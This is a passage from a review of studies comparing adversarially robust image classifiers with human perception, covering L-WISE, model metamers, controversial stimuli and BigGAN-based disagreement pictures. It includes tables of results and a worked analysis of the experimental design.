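If people respond to a robust classifier's features, the same search should be able to make a photograph easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-WISE* by raising the score of each photograph's correct class. They showed people pictures of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. People named 75% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and 84% after PGD had changed them with a synthesis budget of 20. Three standard contrast and lighting tools changed the pixels more but had no significant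 effect on accuracy.

The class score of an unaltered photograph also helped predict whether people would get it right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the photograph that was answered correctly had the higher score 72% of the time.

Talbot and colleagues then used both findings to teach people unfamiliar classes. Learners saw 128 training pictures, guessed each one's class and were then told the right answer. In the first three-quarters of the course, the programme chose photographs with high class scores and exaggerated their features, then gradually introduced harder photographs and smaller changes. The synthesis budget started at 8 and halved after every 16 pictures. The final test used 40 unaltered, randomly chosen photographs.

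 The last 32 of the 128 training pictures were also ordinary photographs.

| | Moths: test accuracy | Moths: training time | Skin lesions: test accuracy | Skin lesions: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47% | 14.0 min | 38% | 13.5 min |
| Exaggerated features only | 58% | 11.8 min | 45% | 13.1 min |
| The same, in shuffled order | 53% | 15.1 min | 39% | 13.3 min |
| Easier photographs only | 49% | 13.9 min | 44% | 11.5 min |
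| The same, in shuffled order | 58% | 12.6 min | 45% | 11.0 min |
| Both methods | 60% | 11.1 min | 47% | 10.5 min |

The moth and skin lesion tasks each had four classes, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. On moths, the combined method raised the margin over guessing from 22 to 35 percentage points. The margin grew by 72% for skin lesions and by 33% for a third task, telling benign from precancerous colon tissue.

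The improvement carried over to unaltered photographs, so at least some of the exaggerated features must distinguish the classes. For one moth species, PGD enlarged a spot on each wing that naturalists also use to identify the species. But synthesis had no clear advantage over choosing easier photographs, and the combined method was not significantly more accurate than the better single methods.

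Exaggerating the differences between benign moles and melanomas also hides how much benign moles vary. With large synthesis budgets, pictures of benign moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, whereas melanomas tend to have irregular borders. The skin photographs came mostly from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that the edits could teach learners to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin.

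### Matching a network's internal response

All of these edits start from a photograph or aim at a class. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead started from noise and changed it until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a particular photograph. They call the result a model metamer. If the network discards only what people also disregard, people who see the metamer should still be able to name the object in the photograph. Participants chose from 16 categories.

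For standard networks, people found Feather and colleagues' metamers harder to recognise when they were matched to later layers, and accuracy was close to chance for the last layers. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier to recognise for all five robust networks, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes as large as the adversarial ones did not have this benefit. However, Zhu and colleagues got recognisable images after training with strong random noise, so the strength of the noise probably matters.

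Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting pictures than without the penalty, but fewer than those from a robust AlexNet with no penalty. This is good evidence that the robust network's weights help make the pictures recognisable, so a better search alone may not replace a robust network. However, the comparison covers only one simple penalty, and searches at many resolutions might do better.

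Some changes to the networks made metamers easier for people to recognise without making the networks more robust. When people could not recognise a metamer, other networks usually could not either, which suggests that much of what a network discards is specific to that network.

### Making two classifiers disagree

A search that raises one classifier's score can succeed with people even if the two agree only in part. Looking for disagreement is a harder test. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for pictures that classifier A assigns to class a and classifier B to class b, by maximising

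$$\min\{P_A(a|x),\; 1-P_A(b|x),\; P_B(b|x),\; 1-P_B(a|x)\}$$

The score is high only if all four numbers are high. If A gives "cat" 95% and "horse" 5%, while B gives "horse" 80% and "cat" 10%, the score is 0.80. (The probabilities need not sum to one, because Golan and colleagues let each network detect several classes in a picture or none.) People can't agree with both classifiers about such an image. The search starts from uniform noise, so any recognisable feature comes from the classifiers.

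Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits and seven of CIFAR-10 photographs. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 820 pictures, and another 60 did the same for the CIFAR-10 classes. The researchers then measured how well each classifier's probabilities correlated with the ratings.

Pictures designed to make two standard classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, so people's ratings counted against both. On digits, a generative model that learns what each digit looks like predicted people's ratings best. An ℓ2-robust classifier came fourth, and an ℓ∞-robust one was in the group that did significantly worse. On CIFAR-10, JEM came first, followed by the two robust classifiers and then the standard ones. JEM's lead over a standard network with the same architecture suggests that learning p(x) helps, although JEM also adjusted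 each picture for 20 steps before classifying it. On the controversial pictures alone, JEM and the robust classifiers did not differ significantly. None of the classifiers predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

When a robust classifier and a standard one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust classifiers disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, according to a later summary in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). This is consistent with the dimension measurements, in which searches that started from noise usually produced unrecognisable images, even for robust networks.

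In pilot runs, some participants rated every class at zero for every unnatural picture. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that each picture contained hints of at least one class and asked them to rate any hint at 25% or more. As a result, the ratings reflect faint resemblances as well as clear recognition.

### Disagreements that contain objects

An unrecognisable picture shows that a classifier is overconfident, but it reveals little about where the line between two classes runs. Reznik and colleagues wanted pictures that people could sort. They searched over the inputs of BigGAN, whose output nearly always contains something like an object, and minimised

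$$-\log P_A(a|x) - \log P_B(b|x)$$

The search adjusted 130 numbers. BigGAN's usual random input made up 128 of them, and the other two set the mixture of the classes a and b. The search used no gradients. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 variations and shifted towards the better ones.

The four classifiers were a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L, all trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4 grey levels. They form six pairs, and the eight classes, which included "lion" and "garbage truck", form 56 ordered pairs. Three pictures for each combination of classifier pair and class pair gave 1,008 pictures. Each of 60 participants judged 168 of them, choosing between the two disputed classes with no time limit, so every picture received ten answers.

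| Predictor of a person's choice | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All | 60.7% to 73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| One other person | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | All | 85.9% |

For the pictures in the first row, the other participants' majority choice matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers scored about 50%, but much of this gap results from the experiment's design.

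### Why the four scores average 50%

Take a picture that the ResNet labels "lion" and Swin labels "race car". A participant has only those two options, so either answer matches exactly one of the classifiers. Write $a_{ij}$ for the share of answers that match classifier i on pictures made to split it from classifier j. Then $a_{ij} + a_{ji} = 1$ for each of the six pairs. Each classifier's score is the average of its three shares, so the mean of the four scores is

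$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_i \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq i} a_{ij} = \frac{6}{12} = \frac{1}{2}$$

apart from small differences in how many pictures of each kind a participant saw. The reported scores, 51.3, 50.8, 49.3 and 48.6, average exactly 50.

A single classifier could still have scored well. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences followed one of the four classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, so the other three must have averaged about 38%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people's preferences than the rest. It can't show how close they are as a group, because four classifiers that matched people equally would each score 50%, whether they matched well or badly.

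The same arithmetic applies when Reznik and colleagues keep only the pictures on which all ten people agreed, or only the answers people said they were certain of. It doesn't apply to their second measure, which also counts how strongly the classifier and the person preferred their choice. On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the ResNet scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

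The 17 uninvolved classifiers provide stronger evidence because the design does not fix their average. Their mean of 67.3% is 14 points below the agreement between two people, and a little over halfway from guessing to that level. They agreed with one another at about the same rate, 67.2%.

Even this 14-point gap depends on how the researchers chose the pictures. They searched for pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree. The other 17 classifiers have similar training and often similar architectures, so many of them may be unreliable on the same pictures. The researchers did not search for pictures on which two people disagree. The gap therefore applies to these unusual pictures and not to everyday photographs, but it still shows that people can consistently sort many pictures that robust classifiers cannot.

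Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree better with people. But with so few classifiers, only a rank correlation of about 0.5 or more could be distinguished from chance, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit of robustness.

### Shared features, different boundaries

Gaziv and colleagues could steer people's answers with a robust classifier, and Reznik and colleagues found robust classifiers that draw the lines between classes differently from people. A small model shows how both can be true. Suppose a person and two classifiers sort pictures into dogs and cats by the sign of a score:

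$$h = u + v, \qquad m_1 = u + w_1, \qquad m_2 = u + w_2$$

The person's score is h, and a positive score means "dog". All three use the feature u, perhaps the shape of the muzzle, but each also uses a feature that the others ignore. Following the gradient of $m_1$ raises u and $w_1$ equally. A step of length 1 raises $m_1$ by 1.41 and the person's score by 0.71, so a long enough search will change any image of a cat until the person also sees a dog.

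The boundaries nevertheless differ. If the features are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the person and the first classifier agree on two thirds of pictures. The similarity to the measured 67% is a coincidence, because Reznik and colleagues did not choose pictures at random. Among pictures with $m_1$ above zero and $m_2$ below zero, the person agrees with each classifier half the time. Searching for disagreement exploits $w_1$ and $w_2$, while searching for a higher score also changes the feature the classifiers share with the person.

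Reznik and colleagues give a similar account and note that their pictures can lie far outside the range that adversarial training covers. They see a hint in the results for JEM that training a classifier to model the images of each class might bring its boundaries closer to people's, but say this has not been tested on ImageNet.

The studies also differ in ways that could affect the size of the mismatch:

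| Study | Robust training | Source of the pictures | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaziv and colleagues | Mainly ℓ2 | Photographs or noise, altered pixel by pixel | One of nine classes after 200 ms |
| Feather and colleagues | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Noise, matched to a photograph's internal response | One of 16 classes |
| Golan and colleagues | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Noise, altered pixel by pixel | Rating for each of ten classes |
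| Reznik and colleagues | ℓ∞ only | BigGAN | One of two classes, no time limit |

The norm may matter most for the pictures in the earlier sections, because most of them came from ℓ2-robust classifiers. ℓ∞ guides influenced people less in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, and the ℓ∞-robust digit classifier predicted people's ratings less well than the ℓ2-robust one. ℓ2-robust ImageNet classifiers might therefore agree with people more often than the 17 that Reznik and colleagues tested.

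The choice of labels also affects people's answers. A person who must choose between "lion" and "container ship" will pick one even if the object looks like neither, and ten people may all pick "lion" because of a patch of tawny colour. Their agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they saw a lion.

Reznik and colleagues also didn't test any standard classifiers on their pictures, so their results don't show whether adversarial training moves a classifier's boundaries closer to people's or further away. They have released the pictures and the answers, which lets others run standard and ℓ2-robust classifiers on the same 1,008 images without recruiting anyone new.
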